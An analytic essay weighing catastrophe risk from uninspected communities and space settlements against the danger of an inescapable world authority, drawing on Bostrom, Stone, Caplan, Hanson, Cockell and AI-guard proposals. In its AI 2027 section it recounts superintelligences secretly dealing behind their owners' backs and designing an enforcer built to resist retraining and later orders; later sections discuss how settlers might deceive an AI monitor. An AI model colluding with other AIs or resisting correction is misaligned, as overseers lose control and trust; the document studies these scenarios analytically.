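Bostrom adds in a note that when many actors can each take some step alone, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. The earlier sum for a thousand uninspected communities is one case of a general formula. If each of *N* communities independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

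1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

Suppose that *p* is one in a million and *T* is 1,000 years. The chance that at least one of ten communities causes a catastrophe is then about 1%. For a hundred communities it is about 10%, and for a thousand about 63%. With 1.6 million communities, enough to hold everyone alive today in groups of five thousand, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year alone would be about 80%.

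At a constant risk *p*, a thousand communities would on average go 1,000 years before the first catastrophe. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) relates David Thorstad's objection to prioritizing the prevention of such catastrophes for the sake of the far future: the more likely they are, the less likely there is to be a far future to protect. Oversight has a similar problem, because an inspection regime that collapses after two centuries only postpones the danger unless something else has reduced *p* by then.

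As before, the total stays bounded if *p* falls fast enough. If it declines smoothly, halving every century, a thousand communities face about a 13% chance of at least one catastrophe over all future time. The expected number of catastrophes is 1,000 × 0.000001 × 100/ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.144). Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close when someone invents an affordable defence.

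A slower decline may not be enough. Suppose the risk is half its starting level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. It approaches zero, but the sum of the risks still grows without limit, because the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. Catastrophe is then certain in theory, but the chance would take more than a million years to reach 63%, and most people would happily accept those odds. If the number of communities also doubles every century while the risk from each one halves, the world is no safer than before. A right to found new settlements therefore works against any improvement in the behaviour of existing ones.

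The formula also casts some doubt on the claim that oversight must reach everybody. If inspectors make 990 of the thousand communities perfectly safe, the risk over 1,000 years from the remaining ten is about 1%. Many people would accept that risk rather than force inspections on those ten. But communities that refuse inspection are unlikely to be typical. If each of the ten is a hundred times as dangerous as the average, the risk is 63% again. Whether to tolerate the exceptions therefore depends heavily on why they refuse. Ten monasteries that object to cameras on principle might be tolerable, but ten groups with something to hide would undo most of the benefit of inspecting the other 990.

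Another weak point is the assumption that communities fail independently. Suppose each of a thousand communities designs its own safeguard against a deadly germ, and each design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If they all share one design with the same 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that all are safe is 99%. When one failure is enough to kill everyone, a thousand simultaneous failures are no worse, so it is much better to share one well-tested design. Variety is better when a failure kills only the community where it happens, because some communities will survive. Supporters of oversight could therefore make a milder demand, that settlers take the common safeguard with them, though someone would still have to check that they haven't switched it off.

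### Settlements around other stars

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, applies the same reasoning to the galaxy. People often recommend settling space as insurance against disasters on Earth. Stone agrees that distance protects against asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, and that spreading far enough protects even against exploding stars. But some disasters could spread on their own. Self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material they find, could carry weapons to every inhabited star. Vacuum decay, if it is possible, would create a bubble of altered physics that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Each new settlement adds another place where someone could start such a disaster.

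Stone gives probabilities for ten dangers, and says that with so much uncertainty they can only be guesses.

| Danger | Could it happen? | Would it end a galactic civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
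| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

If the dangers are independent, these guesses imply a chance of more than 99% that at least one is possible and capable of ending a galactic civilisation. But in a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone's overall estimate that such dangers are real ranges "from 20% to 70% depending on the day", which seems more believable. A commenter on Stone's post objects that most items on the list either allow a defence or rest on shaky physics, and Stone now leans towards thinking that defenders have the advantage in space.

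The estimate matters because something physically impossible will never happen, however much time passes or however many stars people settle. Stone's claim that a catastrophe becomes "effectively 100%" likely assumes the dangers are real. If there is a 50% chance that they are, the overall risk can never exceed 50%. That would still be intolerable if the other half of the argument worked. The follow-up quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total risk below 1% for a thousand years, each system's yearly chance of causing a disaster would have to stay below about one in ten quadrillion.

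Another commenter argues that settlements might escape the calculation by moving apart at close to light speed. That would not work by itself, since a bubble expanding at light speed will eventually overtake anything slower. The commenter's better point is that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, so a catastrophe in one could no longer destroy them all. But this will take 100 billion years or more, and a single group may contain a very large number of settlements.

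Stone thinks the likeliest motive for starting a catastrophe is a wish to end enormous suffering somewhere in the galaxy. A community might discover billions of tormented digital minds that it had no other way to free. The inspector therefore has to prevent cruelty as well as weapons, and Stone's six requirements for a system of government reflect this:

- It spreads through the universe ahead of human settlers, or at least alongside them.
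- Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
- It knows every route to a galactic catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
- It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
- It has the power to stop anyone from starting either.
- It can detect new alien civilisations, and either absorb them or work with them.

This goes well beyond Bostrom's demands. Stone says the requirements for knowledge and power more or less describe God, and concedes that the arrangement has "very authoritarian vibes". He hopes that people might solve the problem of freedom, or find some other solution, during a long period of reflection before anyone leaves. Until then, he would rather nobody left. Someone might catch up with an early ship later, but its passengers might not welcome the new government.

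A reader replied that this worry comes too late, since a civilisation able to reach the stars would already have a superintelligence in charge. Stone answered that AI might make interstellar missions possible some time before anyone builds a superintelligence, so settlers could get away in the interval. Post-AGI governments would then have to decide whether to stop the first ship before they had worked out how to govern later ones.

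The follow-up is less severe. It argues that the danger depends on there being many settlements that are all powerful and differ from one another, so removing any one of these features would help. A central enforcer could limit how many stars each civilisation owns, though Stone admits that this is in "deep tension with free will". Civilisations could instead agree to restrain anyone who exceeded the limit, but a few could ignore the agreement and pool their resources. Or every settlement could have a built-in monitor that looked only for a few forbidden projects and deleted its records of everything else. Stone doesn't choose between these options. He also suggests that advanced civilisations might come to share moral views, in which case few would want to do anything so destructive. If they all ran the same AI, the chance of catastrophe would be close to either zero or one, depending on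 what that AI decided to do.

### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario about superhuman AI, shows how an authority that nobody can overrule might come about by agreement. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The slowdown ending is more hopeful, but Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as a forecast and say explicitly that it is not a recommendation.

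By July 2028 in the slowdown ending, an American company has a superintelligence called Safer-4 and a Chinese company has one called DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 secretly doesn't care about China and offers Safer-4 a deal without its owners' knowledge. The two AIs draft a public peace treaty and a private agreement that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but China's leaders hear only about the public treaty. To enforce both agreements, the AIs design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, even if someone later orders it to do otherwise or tries to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips in stages, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway.

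*AI 2027* says the two sides of its treaty "need not track down every last chip". Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. That is a good answer to a Type-2a danger, in which powerful states have reason to strike, but not to a Type-1 danger. Earlier in the story, researchers ask Safer-3, Safer-4's predecessor, for the most dangerous thing it could do, and it offers plans for a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. A small group with old chips and a stolen copy of Safer-3 couldn't defeat either army, but it might still be able to make such an organism.

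Other countries have no part in the treaty in the chapters that set it out. Russia is resentful and some European leaders want an AI programme of their own, but it is unclear from the story whether Consensus-1 would permit one. A country that bought its chips from the converted factories would import the treaty's enforcer with them, but a country that built its own factory could stay outside the treaty unless somebody stopped it by force.

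The islanders would face a similar choice. If they used new chips, Consensus-1 would run in all their machines even if they turned away every human inspector. If they used old chips, they would avoid it but fall further behind every year and find spare parts harder to get. These chapters do not give the treaty terms that determine whether Consensus-1 would report a plague laboratory, or only preparations for war between America and China.

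Dissenters could not get away by settling an asteroid either, because the AIs have already divided up space. Safer-4 intends to help fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies". This may help Americans who want to leave, but the treaty chapters don't cover whether colonists could write their own laws or refuse the new chips, or how anyone could amend the treaty if it turned out to be a mistake. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

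The same group's later *AI 2040* tries to keep its arrangements reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040* calls for a deal "between all major world powers". That is wider than the treaty in *AI 2027*, though an island that belongs to no major power would still have to be brought in separately.

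## The case that a world without exits is the greater danger

Suppose the inspectors reach everyone, including the islanders, and forty years later the authority that runs the inspections turns cruel. Its subjects have nowhere to flee and no outsiders to help them. Some writers fear this more than an uninspected plague laboratory. They treat exits as insurance, with the world accepting some risk from the people who leave so that somewhere may still be free if the authority becomes oppressive.

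### Caplan on tyranny and the outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human nature and relies on terror to do it. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. He asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

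He leans towards luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Reform began later, under comparatively good conditions, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Succession is therefore the weak point of a totalitarian government, since sooner or later a reformer like Khrushchev, Deng or Gorbachev takes over.

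Caplan thinks the successors softened largely because they had freer neighbours. People in those countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A government could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it couldn't borrow foreign ideas and would eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it.

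A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states sharing the planet, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century. Secession would endanger them because each new independent country might liberalise and make the others look bad. This would give a tyrant good reason to hate the islanders even if they never built a weapon.

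Caplan writes more about what officials see abroad than about where their victims can go. The legal scholar Ilya Somin emphasises refuge in a piece for the Cato Institute, arguing that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it.

Caplan is not very worried about surveillance. Cameras help catch ordinary dissidents, whom totalitarian governments could already control, but they do little to expose the secret sceptic who is about to become leader. He worries more about brain scans that could detect such sceptics, drugs or genetic engineering that could make everyone docile, and medicine that could keep one dictator alive indefinitely. With AGI, a ruler could also leave enforcement to an AI designed never to change its loyalties, much like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

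He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during that time, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork.

Caplan's estimates also fit badly with the rest of his chapter. He writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, and a single government has a 25% chance of becoming totalitarian, the overall risk should be above 12.5%. Perhaps he wouldn't count a loose federation as one country, but then it is unclear which of his estimates applies to an inspection treaty that leaves every country in place.

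Caplan also assumes that a world government will begin democratically or not at all. When Bostrom suggested to him that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest, he replied that nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that nobody can yet rule out a very fast and concentrated intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI and one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. A world government that began that way might never have held an election, which would make the 25% estimate look optimistic.

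When Caplan summarised the chapter on Econlib in 2005, one reader objected that a carefully planned world democracy would be safer than he suggested, because its constitution could divide power and a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another reader replied that politicians already ignore constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if people couldn't leave. The first reader has a point about foreign enemies, which Orwell thought helped dictatorships keep up their fervour, but dictators have also invented enemies at home.

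### East Germany before and after the Wall

Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people left East Germany, a country of some 18 million, many of them by crossing into West Berlin. A large share were young, and many had skills the economy badly needed. In August 1961 the government closed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall, and far fewer people got out after that.

The East German government had survived with an open border. In June 1953, when people could still leave through Berlin, strikes and protests spread across the country, and Soviet tanks put them down. Departures may have helped the government by removing its critics. In later decades it expelled dissidents and released more than 30,000 political prisoners in return for payments from West Germany.

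The pattern changed in September 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans and tens of thousands left. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted "We want out" while others answered "We're staying here". On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Hirschman (1993) used these events to revise his earlier view of exit and voice, because in 1989 the two together brought down the government. One plausible reason is that each departure showed those who stayed that others were unhappy too and that the state was losing control. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) developed a theory of how departures affect collective protest. In an earlier analysis with Hyojoung Kim, Pfaff found that emigration encouraged protest only until too many potential protesters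 had left.

The case supports Caplan, because West Germany gave East Germans both a place to go and a richer country to compare with their own. But West Germany had itself promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it accepted inspections. It could still shelter refugees because the inspectors did not answer to East Germany's rulers. A world authority would be harder to escape, because the body inspecting the refuge might be the one people were fleeing.

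East Germany is a poor guide to a state whose police are AI systems, because it relied on people to enforce its orders. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and even more informers. Commanders in Leipzig chose not to use force against the marchers, and an officer at a Berlin checkpoint opened the barrier on 9 November without clear orders. AI police might have identified the organisers before the first march and obeyed any order to stop it. East Germany also needed its workers, so their departure hurt it far more than it would hurt a government whose machines do the work.

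In such a state, exit might save the people who leave, even if it did nothing to reform the government. Hirschman knew this from experience, having emigrated as a young man after Hitler took power. He traced his interest in exit to "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened Jewish community that he and others left behind (quoted in Heins 2020). He thought the guilt was irrational, because effective protest was no longer possible whether people left or stayed.

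### Hanson on a government that lets nobody leave Earth

Robin Hanson, an economist at Caplan's university, has the same worry about humanity's future in space. He answered an early version of Bostrom's argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (November 2018), a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes most clearly about colonies in a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, which he wrote a few years after a 2021 mathematical model of how civilisations spread through space.

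The "great filter" is Hanson's term for whatever stops dead matter from developing into a civilisation that others could see from far away. He guesses that a substantial part of the filter still lies ahead of humanity, and that the main danger is a stable, restrictive world government. He describes four ways the story could end:

- Fairly free expeditions settle other stars, and their varied cultures compete and evolve. Earth may soon have to contest control of itself with the colonists' strange and powerful descendants.
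- A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years that Earth has left to support advanced life.
- Expeditions leave, but under permanent controls that prevent them from ever challenging Earth or developing in their own way.
- An entrenched world government stops anyone from leaving.

Hanson thinks the second ending is hard to reach because life should recover even from very large disasters, and he calls the third "crazy hard". If a government feared free colonies and couldn't control them from Earth, its only safe choice would be to keep everyone at home. Once there was nothing new to invent, it would not even need to be flexible.

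Some people already recommend this policy. *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the speed of light would otherwise split humanity forever into competing factions that no authority could manage. Forethought's plan to put a superintelligent guard on every probe is an attempt at Hanson's third ending, and it might also mean delaying the first departures. A delay is reasonable if it ends, but the government deciding when to end it would have the most to fear from the colonists.

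A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that if civilisation has half a billion years to recover from a catastrophe, it has just as long to recover from a bad government, which would have to keep control throughout to prevent that recovery. This is a good objection to Hanson's explanation of the empty sky, but the prospect of eventual recovery would be less comforting to people living under a bad government that lasted ten thousand years.

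In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson adds that today's forms of government seem too incompetent to run a whole world for long. He worries more about futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If a world government used futarchy to preserve itself and keep residents happy, it might be very good at preventing rivals while humanity drifted comfortably towards extinction. AGI could provide similar competence without the betting markets. This danger differs from Caplan's because contented residents might not want to leave, and the loss would fall largely on later generations who never had the choice.

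In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a big reason past societies competed so much, which kept their cultures adapting. Like Nozick's case for letting communities experiment, this is a reason to value exits even when there is no threat of tyranny.

### When the refuge is a prison

Leaving Earth would not necessarily make the settlers free. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has argued since 2008 that space is unusually favorable to tyranny. Somebody else may control the air on Mars, so a dissident there might not be able to walk away and keep breathing, as one can on Earth.

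*An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* by Cockell warns that settlers will depend on each other so heavily that they will be easy to control. The laws needed to protect their freedom might be so extensive that they became despotic themselves. Cockell's *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (2009) argues that deadly surroundings push people towards collective control, and that the danger of monopoly is clearest in oxygen production. His *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that vast distances encourage settlements to isolate themselves. Dissidents on Earth might welcome that isolation as protection from a world government, but it would also keep help away from anyone the settlement's own rulers mistreated.

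Introducing his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, Cockell (2022) writes that centralised power is inevitable beyond Earth, because anarchy would lead to disaster where the environment can kill instantly. He wants engineers to make that power harder to abuse. *Freedom Engineering in Space*, published by Space Settlement Progress, reports that he advises against relying on a single oxygen plant. If a settlement had ten plants, each able to supply an eighth of the population, any two could shut down and everyone could still breathe. The extra plants would make power harder to abuse only if different people controlled them.

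Cockell's warning weakens the case for exit as a benefit to settlers more than the case for exit as insurance for humanity. Suppose there are twenty settlements and each has an 80% chance of becoming a tyranny, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays free is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But on average sixteen would be tyrannies whose people couldn't leave. In practice, the chance of at least one free settlement would be lower, because the conditions Cockell describes would affect every settlement.

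### Small colonies and gradual disempowerment

A newer argument for exit concerns people gradually losing power to machines. In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which this happens without any AI staging a coup. In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and use their growing wealth to influence governments and culture. Governments then depend less on their citizens, who find it harder to resist losing more influence.

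In online discussions, some people have proposed small space colonies as a way to escape human disempowerment. The founders would begin in control of their own society, and a few thousand people who agreed about keeping humans in charge could coordinate more easily than eight billion who didn't. AI would also speed up construction in the early stages of disempowerment, but people would have to build the colonies before they lost the resources to pay for them.

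Critics reply that a hostile AI takeover would not be a local problem, and that colonies able to survive without Earth are probably decades away. Supporters answer that their concern is gradual disempowerment, in which no AI pursues anyone, and that AI would make such colonies possible sooner. This answers the first objection by narrowing the claim, but only partly answers the second. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) lists space colonies among the futures whose supporters imagine an unusual independence from the world economy, although the worldwide division of labour is what made people rich. A small colony could replace the missing specialists with AI, but it would then depend on the technology its founders had fled.

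A colony that gave up advanced AI would be like Caplan's hermit kingdoms. It might preserve its way of life for generations, but its neighbours would keep growing stronger and could eventually do what they liked with it. Leaving therefore seems likely to work only if the AI-run world remains indifferent to the colony or a friendly power protects it.

### Weighing two irreversible losses

*Singleton*, an essay on world government, argues that a single authority would reduce most of the large risks to humanity, but that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be such a risk, because it could permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Anarchy could also cause irreversible losses, and Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complains that people who study catastrophes have a libertarian bias and forget its risks.

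Let *x* be the extra chance of catastrophe if the world tolerates uninspected exits, and *y* the extra chance of permanent tyranny if it doesn't. Let *r* be how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Ignoring the chance that both happen, tolerating exits is the better choice when

*x* < *r* × *y*

Caplan's estimates give a rough value for *y* of 24.9 percentage points, the difference between 25% with one country and 0.1% with no fewer countries than today. For *x*, suppose again that each uninspected community has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that oversight would remove this risk. The table shows how many such communities could exist for a thousand years without the expected harm from exits exceeding the expected harm from closing them.

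| Chance of tyranny without exits | Tyranny half as bad as catastrophe | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 25% | 130 | 290 | 690 |
| 50% | 290 | 690 | 6,200 |

If we use Caplan's 25% and count the two outcomes as equally bad, a hundred uninspected communities would be worth the risk, but a thousand would not. If each community were ten times as dangerous, every number in the table would be a tenth as large. So two people with the same values can disagree completely about exits if one expects that a single laboratory will be able to kill billions and the other expects a world government to go bad.

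Caplan's estimates are a shaky basis for *y*. A world in which no countries merge probably differs from a united one in many other ways, so keeping exits open would not by itself lower the risk from 25% to 0.1%. A few small settlements would also be a much weaker check on a world government than some two hundred independent countries, so the true value of *y* is smaller. But oversight would not remove all risk of catastrophe. Caplan points out that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters because subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An inspectorate that turned tyrannical could therefore miss the plague it was set up to prevent.

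The value of *r* is no easier to settle. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, though his estimates are for a totalitarian government that lasts at least a thousand years. Extinction is permanent, but a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, which Bostrom would count as devastation, would leave billions of people who could rebuild. A world dictatorship with reliable AI police might leave its victims less chance of recovery than such a disaster would. The case for exits is much stronger than the table implies if humanity could survive most of the catastrophes that leavers could cause, and weaker if most of them would kill everyone.

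Caplan grants that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he doubts that people can tell when they are in that position, since many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be better than the cure. His opponents don't want to wait until they are certain. The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because a government strong enough to search every freezer might not stop there. His reply would be much weaker if the inspectors could search only for anthrax and someone else could enforce that limit.

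## Leaving a society while staying under inspection

Suppose the islanders and the treaty powers agree that the islanders will have their own laws, courts, schools and money, and in return will admit inspectors who look almost only for engineered plagues and uncontrollable AI. Supporters of this arrangement, called conditional exit, hope it will give most leavers what they want without giving anyone a place to prepare a catastrophe.

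The fullest design is Forethought's plan to put a superintelligent guard on every probe, which it calls a nightwatchman after Nozick's minimal state. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a blog post whose author spent a week visiting Forethought, proposes a similar guard for Earth (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Neither covers every step, but together with some related proposals they suggest a scheme with seven parts:

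1. a licence to leave
2. a short list of forbidden activities
3. an inspection on departure
4. a monitor that lives among the settlers
5. penalties
6. appeals
7. a rule for changing the list

### Permission to leave

Licences have a legal precedent in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires states to oversee non-governmental missions (Haqq-Misra, 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*). A private crew bound for another star would therefore already need some government's approval.

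Avi Parrack, whom Forethought credits with an earlier version of its idea, described a friendlier licence in a forum reply to Jordan Stone. A group that wants to found a civilisation gets a permit. Powerful but tightly restricted AIs, which Parrack calls "servant angels", then escort the settlers to their star, help them build their first factories, and check that the settlement follows the rules. These include a limit on how much any mind there can suffer. Parrack guesses that people who chose to remain ordinary humans could live with almost no oversight.

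Some leavers would not need a licence. Forethought says a probe poses no threat if it travels very slowly or carries no self-replicating machinery. The guard has to be ready before the first launch of a probe that could win a race for territory or set off a galactic catastrophe, but nobody yet knows how advanced such a probe would be. On Earth, a similar threshold would exempt a monastery but cover the islanders, because they have automated factories.

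A determined defector would leave before licensing began, or leave with equipment just below the threshold and build the rest later. Forethought warns that settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower a guard sent after them. This is the main reason to agree on rules before anyone settles deep space. MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* (2025) suggests pushing for an interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty that makes "seizers keepers" clearly illegal, or designing a replacement in case the treaty breaks down once space becomes valuable. His longer essay, *How to make the future better*, argues that this is urgent because a country or company with a brief technological lead could grab unowned resources in the solar system and make its lead permanent.

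The night-watchman post argues that the guard should block early claims altogether. In its hypothetical example, England in 1700 gets the other powers to sign over the galaxy beyond Earth in exchange for Canada. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, since its signatories didn't know what they were giving away and couldn't speak for later generations. So if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to claim it, the guard should stop the probes. In *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues for refusing every licence for effectively irreversible settlement until robust constraints on suffering have been demonstrated.

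A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested a compromise: give people ten times more resources, have everyone watch what goes wrong, and only then give them ten times more again. The islanders might start with a single factory on probation. Gradual licences would reveal mistakes and ordinary recklessness, but not a patient defector who behaved well until the last stage.

### What the settlers may not do

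Forethought's universal code mainly prohibits violating property rights, destroying the universe, and creating astronomical amounts of suffering. Its guard would also stop wasteful races for territory and attempts to disable the guard itself. The night-watchman post focuses on invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences, and leaves single murders to ordinary police.

These lists are short, but some items are much harder to apply than others. Whether someone has released a plague is fairly clear. Property is harder, because somebody has to decide who owns each star before a guard can protect the owner. A defector would look for a harm that nobody had thought to list, or do forbidden work under a permitted description, since much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make germs. A list limited to catastrophes does not stop a settlement that obeys every rule from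 outgrowing its neighbours.

The inspection on departure works best for things that settlers can't easily make themselves, such as dangerous germs or a stolen AI. Inspectors can also ask each passenger in private whether they want to go, which would help people whose families or leaders had pressured them. But a crew can carry a weapon's design in its computers or receive it by radio later, and a factory that can build most things can probably build the weapon too. Inspections have to continue after departure, because after a few years of mining and manufacturing, the original cargo would be a poor guide to what the settlement could do.

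### A guard that travels with the settlers

In Forethought's plan, the guard that stays with the settlers is always strong enough to defeat them. It monitors their industrial growth, ensures any new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it, and lets probes leave only with another copy of the guard aboard. Forethought expects it to monitor perhaps every large industrial site, but hopes it would not need to follow individuals around the way Bostrom's freedom tags do.

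That hope is more plausible in space than on the island. Building a probe that can reach another star at near light speed presumably takes a lot of industry, but Bostrom's five semi-skilled people could make a germ in a small laboratory. A monitor that only visited large factories would miss them. So on Earth, even a very short list could require quite intrusive searches.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that it is technically feasible for an institution built from AI to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. If so, an AI guard could keep enforcing the same few rules for thousands of years with nobody from home to check on it. The paper discusses only briefly whether anyone would want such an institution.

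The first difficulty is recording the rules. Written law gives limited detail, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. But people could store a whole AI mind that had discussed the rules at length with those who made them and could apply the rules to new cases.

The second difficulty is preserving that mind, which can be done by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose each copy of a single digit has a one in 1,000 chance of changing by accident between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the record goes wrong only if at least two change, and the chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies it is about one in 100 million. A computer can protect its calculations the same way, by running each part several times and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps needs roughly *w* log *w* steps when protected, so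 going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the overhead per step. Keeping copies in many places also protects against earthquakes and asteroids.

This shows that a guard can arrive at a distant star with exactly the rules it left with. It might still change its mind after arriving, because an AI has to learn about its surroundings, and learning could alter its goals even if every calculation is correct. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies:

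- The institution often resets its AIs to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
- AIs that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot, and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
- For a hard decision, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original mind, tells each one the facts in a different order, and has them compare their conclusions.
- If some argument keeps unsettling the AIs, the institution can keep them away from it, even at the cost of halting progress in philosophy.

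The same procedure can work across many settlements. If two copies meet after centuries apart and their habits have diverged, they can resolve the differences using a method both have had from the start.

The argument depends on some large assumptions. Majority voting works only if the copies fail independently, so it can't correct a mistake in the original design, which every copy would preserve. The argument also assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than usual for an institution that has already suppressed its competitors, because it can use slow and wasteful safety methods. They are less confident about building such AI and preventing drift than about storing information. Still, unless aliens interfere, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

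Finnveden and colleagues make another assumption that matters more to the settlers, which is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The guard would therefore have to dominate each settlement from its first day. They also say that such an institution would have to prevent, among other things, people leaving to settle empty space beyond its control. It would be stable partly because nobody could get out, though they note that it could still let its population change the rules by voting.

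A settler who couldn't defeat the guard would try to deceive it by splitting a forbidden project into parts that each looked innocent, or to corrupt the instructions it received from home. A guard that refused all instructions couldn't be misled by corrupted ones, but then nobody could correct its mistakes.

### Penalties and appeals

Both proposals rely on prevention rather than punishment to deal with the worst dangers. In the night-watchman post, if Russia prepares to invade Poland, the guard first tells Russia that the invasion will fail. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the guard destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

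Penalties are more useful against lesser offences, such as covering a sensor or keeping inspectors out of a building. The inspectors could close one laboratory, then suspend trade, and finally withdraw the settlement's licence. A defector might commit small violations to see how the inspectors respond, or decide that some privacy is worth a fine. Harsher penalties would also harm people who had no part in the offence, including the islanders' children.

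False alarms are a strong reason for a mild first response. Suppose there are a thousand settlements, each with a one in a million chance of starting a forbidden project in any given year, and that the monitor falsely accuses any given settlement only once in a thousand years. There would be about one false alarm a year, but only one real project every thousand years. An authority that destroyed every settlement it suspected would destroy about a thousand innocent ones for each guilty one, so its first response should be something it can undo, such as stopping work in the suspected building while someone investigates.

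Somebody then has to hear the islanders' side. The night-watchman post proposes a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI advisers to resolve ambiguities in the guard's duties, much as courts interpret statutes. The guard might instead predict what such a panel would agree on, or work out what bargain the great powers would strike, weighted by their strength. The last option would worry the islanders, who have almost no strength to bargain with.

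A defector would use appeals to gain time, so disputed work should stay stopped until the court rules. A slow court would be hard on an honest laboratory. A settlement around another star could wait years for a ruling from home because of the signal delay, so the court would have to travel with the settlers too. A fresh copy of the original guard could hear the case, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for difficult decisions. It might notice that the working guard had drifted, but it would be a poor judge of a complaint that the guard had been unfair from the beginning.

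### Tegmark's sectors and Heinlein's Coventry

Two fictional worlds show roughly what happens with plenty of inspection and with very little. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a benevolent AI dictator that divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes. Some are religious, some are for art or games, and a libertarian sector has no local rules. Anyone may move between sectors, and the AI teaches every child that the others exist. A few universal rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector.

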